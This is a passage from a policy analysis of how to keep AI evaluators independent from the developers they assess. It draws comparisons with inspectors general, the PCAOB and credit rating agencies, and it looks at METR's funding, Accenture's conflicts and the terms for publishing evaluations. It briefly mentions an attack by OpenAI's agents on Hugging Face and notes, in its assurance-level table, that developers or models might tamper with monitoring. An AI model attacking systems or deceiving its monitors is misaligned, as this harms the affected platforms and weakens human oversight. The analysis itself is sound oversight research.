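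Collusion also threatens longer chains of overseers. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, analysed guardians who have no ethical motives and watch one another in a line. If any two neighbours can strike a deal to avoid a punishment, no limited reward or penalty will make the chain work. This result does not cover the honest "intervenors" Hurwicz described. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings were the last link, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the benefits might fade if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

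### Shopping for credit ratings

Banks that shopped around for credit ratings before 2008 would have got inflated ones even if every agency had been honest. Suppose each of three agencies mistakenly overrates one package of loans in five, and their mistakes are independent. A bank that picks the most favourable opinion will get an inflated rating with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, compared with 20% if it had used a single agency. A developer that chose among several honest AI evaluators by their preliminary impressions would also raise its chances of an inflated result.

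Agencies also seem to have skewed their ratings to keep clients. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011. In one, Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the staff who monitored existing ratings judged complex packages of debt more accurately than the staff who rated them for clients. The gap between the two groups' assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently had people who could recognise a bad package, so incompetence alone doesn't explain its mistakes.

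In the other study, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. The agencies may have used different methods, but that would not obviously explain why the gap was larger in those cases.

Reforms dealt with parts of the problem. In 2008, Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required banks to pay for ratings upfront. Banks could still ignore a strict agency's opinion, but they had to pay for it. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies can sell to the companies they rate. The Senate had voted to let a public board assign an agency to each new package of loans, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea, and the SEC never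 set up such a system. In 2013, two years before Gujarat's reform, Duflo and colleagues said they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Donations to METR

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its assessments. It took none from OpenAI for its report on the company's agents and their attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to CNBC (2026). Donations fund most of its work. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If each of 50 people cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the new money would last almost three years, so METR could keep operating even if it offended a developer.

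Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's donors. It also lists Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all closely linked to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has spent heavily on AI risk. The list covers METR's donors in general, not specifically the sources of the $71 million.

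METR's *Why donate?* presents this wide range of donors as a source of independence, but that depends on how evenly they share the cost. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reported about $17 million from one initiative that brings donors together to fund large projects. This was more than the total contributions METR received that year, though the donors may have spread the payments over several years.

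A donor's wealth can also depend on a developer. METR's donation page rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but does not mention outside investors. In September 2026, the Substack author Kevin Bass claimed that Anthropic shares linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were helping to fund METR through philanthropic organisations. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of those organisations, said the shares had not literally gone to it. Bass's claim about the money, even if true, would not show that anyone had influenced METR's findings.

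The AI companies also let METR use their models without paying for all the computing, which would otherwise be a large expense. NPR quoted METR as admitting that this, along with its work on unreleased models, gives it a reason to keep a "cordial relationship" with the companies.

### Evaluators that sell services

Other evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It can grow without donors, but its investors will expect a return. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warned in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are so small that they could come to depend on regular contracts from a single AI company.

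Accenture, Anthropic's embedded evaluator, does not have that problem, but it does more than one kind of business with the company. Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation, in which staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test safeguards and assess whether Anthropic's models behave in line with human values. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That partnership promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses, and it looks very much like the "other significant commercial business" that the evaluators' open letter proposed to prohibit.

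The joint business could matter more to Accenture than the evaluation fee. Suppose Accenture earned $20 million a year from the evaluation and $200 million from the joint business. If a harsh report cost Accenture a tenth of the joint business, it would lose as much as the evaluation brings in. A pooled fund for evaluations would not remove this pressure, because the money at stake comes from a different contract.

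Anthropic defended paying Accenture directly by saying the work was important and urgent. It acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said that, in the long term, the money should come from "pooled or government sources." It is also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds. These statements cover the fee but not the joint business group. When NPR asked about the group, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred to press releases that did not address the potential conflict.

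OpenAI's arrangements were less clear. In early October 2026, it said publicly that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. It described this work as an extension of its collaboration with groups such as METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI.

### Staff with ties to developers

An organisation can refuse a developer's money and still employ people who own shares in the developer. An employee with $2 million of shares would lose $60,000 on paper if a critical report lowered the share price by 3%. The same person might profit from a harsh report on a rival developer.

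People move between evaluators and developers quite often. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that METR's staff included former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Joe Benton left Anthropic to join METR in 2026. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Under a policy it adopted recently, METR weighs potential bias against the skills a project needs.

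Evaluators can't simply avoid people with ties to developers. Robin Bloomfield, the founder of a British consultancy on the safety of critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise would probably have crossed paths during their careers. Former employees may also know which questions a developer would rather not answer.

### What each remedy removes

Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. They also want other ways of paying auditors explored urgently. The main options remove different kinds of dependence.

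| Remedy | Dependence it removes | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pool | The evaluator's fee no longer comes directly from the developer it assesses | Developers can leave the pool, and they still control access |
| Compulsory levy | Developers can no longer withhold the money | Whoever distributes the money has influence, and developers still control access |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer can no longer pick a lenient evaluator | The evaluator needs the assigner's approval and the developer's cooperation |
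| Payment by insurers | The evaluator's client loses money if the model causes insured harm | Insurers want to sell policies, and developers control access unless cover depends on it |
| Payment by government | The evaluator no longer needs the developer's money | Politicians set the budget, and developers control access unless a law says otherwise |
| Disclosure | None, though readers can allow for known conflicts | Every financial and personal tie, and the need for access |
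| Cooling-off periods | Recent employees do not judge their old company, and evaluators cannot join an auditee at once | Later job offers, friendships, unsold shares and the need for access |

Pooled money would help an evaluator that depends on developers' fees. In the earlier example, publishing an unflattering finding carried a 30% chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 150, while softening it had an expected loss of 100. Suppose half of the 500 was fees from the developer and half was the value of access to its models. If a pool kept paying the fees, the expected loss from publishing would fall to 30% of 250, or 75. That is less than the 100 from softening, so the evaluator would do better to publish. An evaluator like METR, which receives no fees, would gain much less from the pool because almost its entire loss would come from losing access.

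A voluntary pool also gives large contributors some influence. If five developers each contribute $20 million, one that dislikes an evaluator can threaten to withdraw a fifth of the funding. Germany's TÜV inspection organisations grew out of a voluntary scheme, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. They had good reason to keep paying for strict inspections, because an exploding boiler would wreck its owner's factory. But much of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company, so a compulsory levy like the one that funds the PCAOB is probably safer.

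Having a third party assign evaluators comes closest to the Gujarat system, but random assignment does little when only a few evaluators can do the work. If three can test for biological risks, a developer still has a one-in-three chance of getting the one it would have chosen. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than one year for financial auditors, who similarly have to learn a client's books. Paying evaluators extra for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would partly address Scholl's objection that assignment weakens competition.

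Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement. With these in place, a developer could not seek out the evaluator that asked for the least access or gave it the most control over the report, but it could still choose one with a reputation for lenient conclusions.

If the law made insurance compulsory, insurers could refuse to cover a developer that kept evaluators out. But an insurer cares only about the harm it has to pay for. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer pays for only 2% of the damage. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly.

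Disclosure and cooling-off periods are cheaper, and evaluators can adopt them without a new institution. A cooling-off rule might bar someone who had just left Anthropic from assessing that company for a year, but they could still assess other developers' models. The evaluator would have to check whether they had kept shares in Anthropic, which would give them an interest in a rival's poor result. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they rarely know by how much, and they can't turn to a better evaluator if the developer has given only one access.

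### Access without payment

Gujarat's auditors had access to factories because the law required audits. A factory that did not submit one risked losing its water and electricity, but roughly 30% of those in the experiment still submitted none in a given year. Some of these factories disputed that the rules applied to them. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could have run its pollution-control equipment just for that day.

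Most AI evaluators have no comparable legal backing. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who signed the open letter, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Even if a developer could not choose or pay its evaluator, it could still decide which models, records and employees the evaluator has access to, and the evaluator might soften its report to get more access next time.

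Access to employees may be the hardest part to secure. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed their account. Balesni also reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Whoever is right about the firings, no funding arrangement would make up for information that employees are too afraid to share with an evaluator.

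Repeat checks could work better for AI than they did for pollution if evaluators had guaranteed access. A factory's emissions can change in the ten days between an audit and a repeat reading, but a developer can store the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested. A second evaluator could then rerun a random fifth of the tests on that version. Part of the first evaluator's pay could depend on whether the results matched, and someone other than the developer would provide the money.

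Inspectors general avoid most of these problems because Congress guarantees their access by statute and funds their work through appropriations. But Congress can also cut an office's budget after an unwelcome report, and the White House can hold up funding, as it did with CIGIE's in 2025. A publicly funded AI evaluator would face the same risk, particularly when it tested a model the government wanted to use.

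## Can an auditor be dismissed for cause without being controlled?

Dismissing the head of an audit office is a faster way to control it than cutting its budget. Someone needs the power to do so, because an auditor who misleads the legislature or bullies staff could otherwise stay for years. But an official with that power can usually dismiss a good auditor too, and the auditors who remain will know that they could also be dismissed.

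Suppose five of 100 auditors are bad, and an official who can dismiss auditors on his own removes four of the five, along with ten good ones whose reports embarrassed him. Now suppose a second body has to agree, and it approves 90% of the justified dismissals and 10% of the others. On average, 3.6 bad auditors and one good one lose their jobs. Nine more good auditors stay, though each bad one is also slightly more likely to stay. If the official picks the second body's members and they approve every dismissal he proposes, four bad auditors and ten good ones lose their jobs, as before.

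### What a President has to tell Congress

Congress gave inspectors general weaker protection than this. Under the 1978 Act, the President could remove one for any reason but had to explain the removal to both houses. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the presidentially appointed inspectors general when he took office in January 1981. Members of both parties objected, and he later reappointed some of those he had dismissed. For more than four decades after that, no President removed an inspector general at the start of a term, according to the think tank CBPP (2025).

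In 2008, Congress required the President to send it his reasons 30 days before removing an inspector general, but it did not say how detailed they had to be. The next year, Barack Obama wrote only that he no longer had the fullest confidence in Gerald Walpin, an inspector general who had investigated one of Obama's political allies. The White House gave more detail after senators complained. Walpin sued to get his job back and lost.

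Donald Trump also cited a loss of confidence when he removed two inspectors general in 2020, and he rebuffed lawmakers who asked for a fuller explanation (The Washington Times, 2025). One of the two had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to give "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general (quoted in Law & Crime).

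The 2022 law also requires the President to choose a temporary replacement who is an inspector general or a senior member of an inspector general's staff, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). This makes a dismissal less useful to a President who wants to stop an investigation, because an experienced auditor takes over until the Senate confirms a successor.

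### Seventeen dismissals by email

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. Each got a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to devices and buildings. Congress received neither the 30 days' notice nor any case-specific reasons. Hannibal Ware, CIGIE's chair and one of the 17, told the White House that the removals did not meet the legal requirements.

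The dismissals do not look like a response to misconduct. They covered all but two of the Cabinet departments' inspectors general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. One of the two who stayed, Joseph Cuffari at Homeland Security, was the one whom a panel of his peers had recently recommended for possible removal, as CBPP pointed out.

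Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued in February 2025. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reported the Justice Department's argument that the law lets the President remove an inspector general "at any time and with no preconditions". The department argued that the duty to notify Congress did not limit this power because it is in a separate sentence of the law.

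Judge Ana Reyes rejected this reading on 24 September 2025 and found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she did not reinstate anyone. A court can order such a reinstatement only if the plaintiffs would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which is harm that money cannot remedy. Under the Act, they were due only 30 more days in office, and Reyes wrote that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported. If she had reinstated them, the President could have sent the notice and removed them again a month later.

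She considered the harm to the eight officials. But the notice rule mainly protects Congress and the public. Without notice, Congress loses its chance to object and the public gets no explanation. The plaintiffs did argue that the dismissals would encourage wrongdoing in the agencies, and some senators filed a supporting brief, but Congress itself was not a party.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* listed no appeal as of July 2026. Reyes had put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a related dispute, and in July she told both sides to prepare for a final decision without a trial. The eight could still win money, but if an inspector general earns $200,000 a year, pay for the missing 30 days of notice comes to about $16,000. An award of that size, paid by taxpayers, would do little to deter a President who wants to remove someone immediately.

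### What the Supreme Court has left open

In the related case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on 29 June 2026 for Trump, who had removed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without the cause that the law required. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one President, so anyone who exercises part of that power must answer to him and be removable at will. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

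The ruling did not directly weaken the protection of presidentially appointed inspectors general, since the President could already remove them for any reason. But it makes a law giving them stronger protection unlikely to survive. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. Inspectors general subpoena contractors and investigate people who claim benefits, so a court would probably count at least part of their work as executive power. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power, but his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve.

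The notice requirement has a better chance of being upheld, because it delays a removal by 30 days but does not forbid it. Reyes did not decide whether it is constitutional. The Court also did not say whether the President can directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint, or whether Congress can restrict their removal. Agency heads appoint half of the 70 statutory inspectors general.

Congress could avoid the problem by moving inspectors general into the legislative branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. But under a 1986 ruling, officials whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Inspectors general who worked for Congress could still audit and report, but they would probably have to stop making arrests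 and running criminal investigations. They would also be outsiders when they asked an agency for its records.

### How one budget decision stopped the Integrity Committee

The White House can also weaken the whole system without dismissing anyone. CIGIE gets most of its money from its members, who pay a year in advance into a fund that never expires, which should protect it from government shutdowns. But no federal agency can spend its money until the White House budget office, OMB, formally releases it, a step called apportionment.

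On 26 September 2025, OMB staff told CIGIE about a "policy decision" to release no money to it for the 2026 fiscal year, although CIGIE's fund held at least $27 million. CIGIE sent its staff home and closed on 1 October. This account comes from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which the group and two others later filed against OMB.

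An OMB spokesperson told MeriTalk that inspectors general had "become corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". For example, OMB cited a House investigation's claim that a report by the Pentagon's inspector general had misrepresented when the National Guard deployed on 6 January 2021. OMB also said a 2019 report by the Justice Department's inspector general was misleading. That report found no evidence of political bias in the decision to investigate Trump's campaign and Russia. CIGIE does not write or approve individual inspectors general's reports.

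CBS News reported that Mark Lee Greenblatt, a former CIGIE chair, alleged that the administration was punishing CIGIE for its review of Cuffari, an inspector general whom Trump had appointed in his first term. OMB did not give this as a reason, but some conservatives had attacked CIGIE over its findings about Cuffari.

Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected in a letter that asked what legal authority OMB had and why it could not review CIGIE's work while CIGIE stayed open (Office of Senator Grassley, 2025). On 18 November, OMB released $4.287 million, roughly a sixth of the fund, to last until 30 January 2026. It also planned a "programmatic review" of CIGIE, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it*. The three groups sued on 17 December, arguing that OMB had no power to withhold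 the money on policy grounds.

The closure also stopped the Integrity Committee, which could not work on cases or take complaints through its online form for almost seven weeks. OMB had claimed that some inspectors general were corrupt, yet it had shut down the main body that investigates them. One of the groups that sued was considering a complaint about an inspector general who had allegedly investigated its client in retaliation, and that client needed the council open as much as any honest inspector general did.

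The committee's caseload is consistent with the groups' claim that it could do less after it reopened. In the 2024 fiscal year, it received 3,471 messages and opened 141 cases from them. At an annual rate, CREW's figures for October 2025 to March 2026 show 13% fewer complaints and 42% fewer reviews. However, the two counts may use different definitions, and the committee was closed for about a quarter of those six months.

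In February 2025, the President had already dismissed two other people with a part in this process: the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which helps sort complaints, and the director of the Office of Government Ethics, who sits on the Integrity Committee by law. One elected official could therefore remove the auditors, replace some of their overseers and stop funding the rest.

CIGIE survived into late 2026. It was working again by the summer, when it responded to GAO's audit of the Integrity Committee. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* (2025) still lists the lawsuit as ongoing. The bill to abolish CIGIE had passed committee but had no date for a full House vote when American Oversight wrote about it on 24 September.

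That bill would make OMB's influence permanent. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, reported that the bill's supporters point to the committee's missed deadlines. POGO's *Dont Put Independent Watchdog Office Under White House Control* warns that OMB could set the priorities of an inspector general who is investigating whether OMB unlawfully withheld money.

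### What the dismissals did to those who stayed

The administration's best argument is the constitutional case for presidential control, which *Slaughter* has strengthened. A new President may also have a practical reason to avoid the 30-day notice period, since an official who knows that dismissal is coming could use the time to rush out reports or copy files. Florida, Tennessee and Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, filed briefs supporting the administration.

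Critics say that Trump used the power to stop unwelcome scrutiny. The advocacy group Public Citizen claimed in March 2026 that he had removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined, and that several removals closely followed critical reports. For example, Paul Martin, the inspector general of the aid agency USAID, lost his job in February 2025, a day after his office warned that the administration's cuts had left it largely unable to monitor aid. The timing is good evidence that his removal was retaliation. The same argument is harder to make for the 17 inspectors general removed together in January, because not all of them had just published something critical.

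Even dismissals without a retaliatory motive can frighten other auditors. In POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt to Defang Watchdogs*, a former inspector general described the message to those who remained as "Keep your head down, or it is going to get chopped off". Vague reasons make this worse, because a reason like "changing priorities" could apply to anyone. If the President says exactly what one inspector general did wrong, the others know what to avoid.

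The President's replacements can also gain influence over the overseers. In 2025 the Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason, Trump's nominee, as inspector general for veterans affairs, replacing one of the eight who sued. She now chairs CIGIE and so appoints most of the Integrity Committee. Her colleagues elected her as chair, but a President who replaces enough inspectors general changes who votes in that election. This does not show that she has favoured anyone.

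Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* calls the legal protections against removal "super-thin" and argues that inspectors general owed much of their independence to custom, which Congress used to enforce. The events of 2025 support this, because the law requiring notice of removal was stricter than it had ever been but did not affect which inspectors general kept their jobs.

### How the PCAOB lost its protection

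Members of the PCAOB, which inspects company auditors, once had the protection that critics want for inspectors general. The SEC could remove them only for good cause, and lawyers generally assumed that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. A small Nevada accounting firm that the board's inspectors had criticised helped challenge this arrangement. In 2010, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the two layers of protection together left the President too little control. It struck down the board members' protection but left the board's powers intact.

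Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* cites this ruling as one obstacle to protecting inspectors general in the same way. *Slaughter* has since weakened SEC commissioners' protection from removal too. If the President can now dismiss commissioners at will, he can keep doing so until a majority is willing to replace the PCAOB's board.

Both parties have used the SEC's freedom to change the board. In June 2021, under a Democratic majority, the SEC removed the board's chairman, William Duhnke, and invited candidates for all five seats. Critics had accused Duhnke of letting enforcement weaken. The SEC's two Republican commissioners objected that the process was rushed. Duhnke's successor, Erica Williams, brought more cases and imposed larger fines. She resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new Republican chairman, Paul Atkins.

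The House of Representatives had voted that May to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out. In January 2026, the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other board members. It also approved a smaller PCAOB budget for the year, with much lower salaries for the board.

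An accounting firm that dislikes a strict board can therefore wait for the next election. The effect on inspections is probably smaller than on penalties, because career staff carry out the inspections and have kept reporting faults under each chairman. But the pay cuts matter to the PCAOB's value as a model for AI, since proposals to copy it rely on its freedom to pay more than the civil service does.

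### Five ways to limit a dismissal power

Lawmakers have given some other auditors stronger protection. The table compares them with the cases above and with an AI evaluator, which a company can currently drop by not renewing an agreement.

| Auditor or overseer | Who can remove them | On what grounds | Length of term | Who must hear the reasons | Who controls the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
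| Inspector general appointed by the President | The President | Any | None | Congress, 30 days before | Congress, but OMB releases it |
| Inspector general of the Postal Service | At least seven of its governors | Cause only | Seven years | Congress, 30 days before | Congress, from postal revenue |
| Comptroller General, the head of GAO | Congress, by joint resolution or impeachment | Causes listed in law for a resolution | 15 years | Both houses, which vote | Congress |
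| PCAOB board member | The SEC | Any | Five years | Nobody outside the SEC | Listed companies pay a levy, but the SEC approves the budget |
| AI evaluator | The developer | Any | As long as the agreement | Nobody | Donors, clients or a government, but the developer controls access |

The Supreme Court's rulings on presidential power do not apply to a contract between two private organisations. A developer could already promise not to drop an evaluator without good cause, and a legislature could require such promises. The rulings would matter for a new federal body that licensed and fined evaluators, because the President could probably remove its leaders at will. The President could not remove the leaders of a state agency such as California's.

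A contract could list the causes for which a developer may dismiss an evaluator, such as leaking details of an unreleased model, inventing results, or hiding a financial interest, and could rule out unflattering conclusions as a cause. But a developer could easily get around the list. Someone who handles thousands of confidential files will sooner or later break a minor security rule, and the developer could wait for that mistake and cite it. So someone other than the developer has to judge whether the breach was serious.

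A fixed term, such as two years or the developer's next three major models, stops a developer from quietly dropping an evaluator early, because it would have to break the agreement openly. The evaluator will still worry about renewal as the term nears its end. The head of Britain's National Audit Office doesn't have this worry because the post is limited to a single term, but there are too few AI evaluators to copy that rule. With four qualified evaluators and single two-year terms, a developer would run out after eight years. Letting a pooled fund or a public agency decide on renewal would be more practical.

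That body could also receive the reasons for any dismissal. A committee of the developer's own board is a weaker choice, because its members have an interest in the company's success. The lawsuit over the 17 dismissals also shows why a notice rule needs a remedy. A contract could keep the evaluator's access open until the second body has read the reasons. If the developer cut off access anyway, the contract could require it to pay a large fixed sum and announce the cutoff.

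Funding is independent only if the final step, releasing the money, is independent too. CIGIE's fund never expired, but CIGIE still closed when one official refused to sign. CIGIE has asked Congress to give inspectors general multi-year funding and protection from budget cuts by their agencies, but multi-year funding would not have helped in October 2025. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, proposed exempting inspectors general from OMB's control over spending, and that would have helped. A developer can't take back a grant that is already in an AI evaluator's bank account, but it can cut off free computing and access to an unreleased model in seconds.

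Dismissal also does less damage if the person who can dismiss an auditor doesn't control its reports. Cuffari's office had failed to post two of its twice-yearly summaries, and FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office* suggested that needing the secretary's sign-off might have contributed. When CIGIE closed, 28 inspectors general lost the websites it hosted, although nobody had dismissed them for their findings that day. An AI evaluator could guard against both problems by keeping its finished reports outside the developer's systems and having a contractual right to publish them after it leaves. The developer could ask to have dangerous details removed, and the second body would decide.

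A developer would still need to act quickly if it suspected an employee of an evaluator of stealing a model. It could suspend that person's access at once and give its evidence to the second body, which would have perhaps two weeks to confirm or end the suspension. A colleague from the same evaluator could continue the work during that time, so that making an accusation would not give the developer two weeks without supervision.

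## Can anyone outside check an AI evaluator's work?

Deciding whether a developer dismissed an evaluator fairly often requires knowing whether the evaluator's work was any good. Another auditor can check an inspector general's work. Suppose an inspector general's office samples 200 benefit payments and reports that 18 were improper. The Yellow Book requires the office to keep a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could follow from the sample to the conclusions. A year later, a reviewer can see which 200 payments the team drew and ask why it rejected one and accepted a similar one. The reviewer has lawful access to the file and a written standard to compare it with, and the bank records have not changed since the audit.

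An AI evaluator's work is much harder to re-examine. The model may be secret, so nobody else can repeat the test. Even a public model may be withdrawn within months. Its developer can also add a tool or loosen a filter without changing the model's name, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". If an outsider repeats an evaluator's March test in June and gets a different result, the evaluator may have made a mistake or the product may have changed.

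Evaluators also have no agreed standard for how hard they should try to make a model succeed. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR replied that the model could plausibly do many hour-long programming tasks if someone built expensive software around it, for example to make 1,000 attempts and take a vote. Both statements could be true, and a reviewer would have no rule for deciding whether an evaluator that made only ten attempts had been careless.

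Confidentiality contracts can limit outside checks even when the model is public. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Before its release, METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether a malicious actor could retrain it to be dangerous, and made 17 recommendations. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public post to OpenAI for approval. An outsider could repeat the experiments on the model but could not check whether METR's account of its recommendations was complete.

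### Four levels of assurance

Readers usually can't check an evaluator's work themselves, so they need to know how much of it relies on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues designed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show this. The paper's cost figures are very rough guesses.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What a reader can conclude | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
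| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take unusual effort to bring out; practices that differ from the documents |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Test logs, safety documents, records of decisions, interviews with staff | The developer did what it claimed in the areas the auditor sampled | Problems elsewhere; undisclosed training; long-running concealment |
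| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models, including their inner workings, and any decision or process | The auditor would probably have noticed any major undisclosed training or release | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The developer is keeping its commitments even if it has tried to cheat | Forms of cheating that nobody has thought of |

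Suppose a developer claims to test every new model's hacking ability before release. At the first level, an evaluator might spend three weeks testing one model and find no sign that it can reliably help with new kinds of attack. At the second, it would also rerun some of the developer's own tests and check the company's records to see whether the required people approved a release. At the third, it would look for models that had skipped the tests. If managers had falsified the records, the evaluator could be confident of its answer only at the fourth level.

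Higher levels also protect readers from reports that are accurate about one part of a company but misleading about the whole. A developer may have a dozen models in use and show the evaluator only the one that behaves best. Its public chatbot may be secure while the files that contain the model are easy to steal. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They also want each report to list the assumptions behind its conclusions and to expire when those assumptions stop being true.

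The levels would help readers only if evaluators applied them honestly, and nobody has the job of checking whether a "level 2" audit deserves the label. The paper forecast that level 2 would become achievable by mid-2026 and suggested that level 3 might follow in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

### Negotiating what evaluators may publish

The embedded evaluator agreements of late 2026 were the first chance to get well beyond level 1, but the parties had to settle the evaluators' independence as well as their access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people whom Reuters did not name. The companies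 feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and stopping anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

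These replies leave the companies with much control. Anthropic confirmed that it would approve some reports. A company that can redact confidential evidence can come close to having editorial control over findings that rely on it. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

METR and Redwood Research had faced a milder form of this pressure when they investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents had influenced some of their drafting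 and redaction decisions. Comparing the drafts would show how much the emphasis changed, but only OpenAI and the evaluators have them.

### The terms of October and November 2026

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk evaluators, according to the French technology site Clubic. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged conversations and the design of its models, though it says it will generally try to share design details when the question is important enough. The embedded team can't share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

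Only METR gets these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators:

- In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates specific questions with whatever access Anthropic gives it, and publishes only with Anthropic's consent.
- In the middle tier, it sees more and can publish freely, except for redactions in categories fixed in advance.
- In the top tier, it also gets access close to an employee's.

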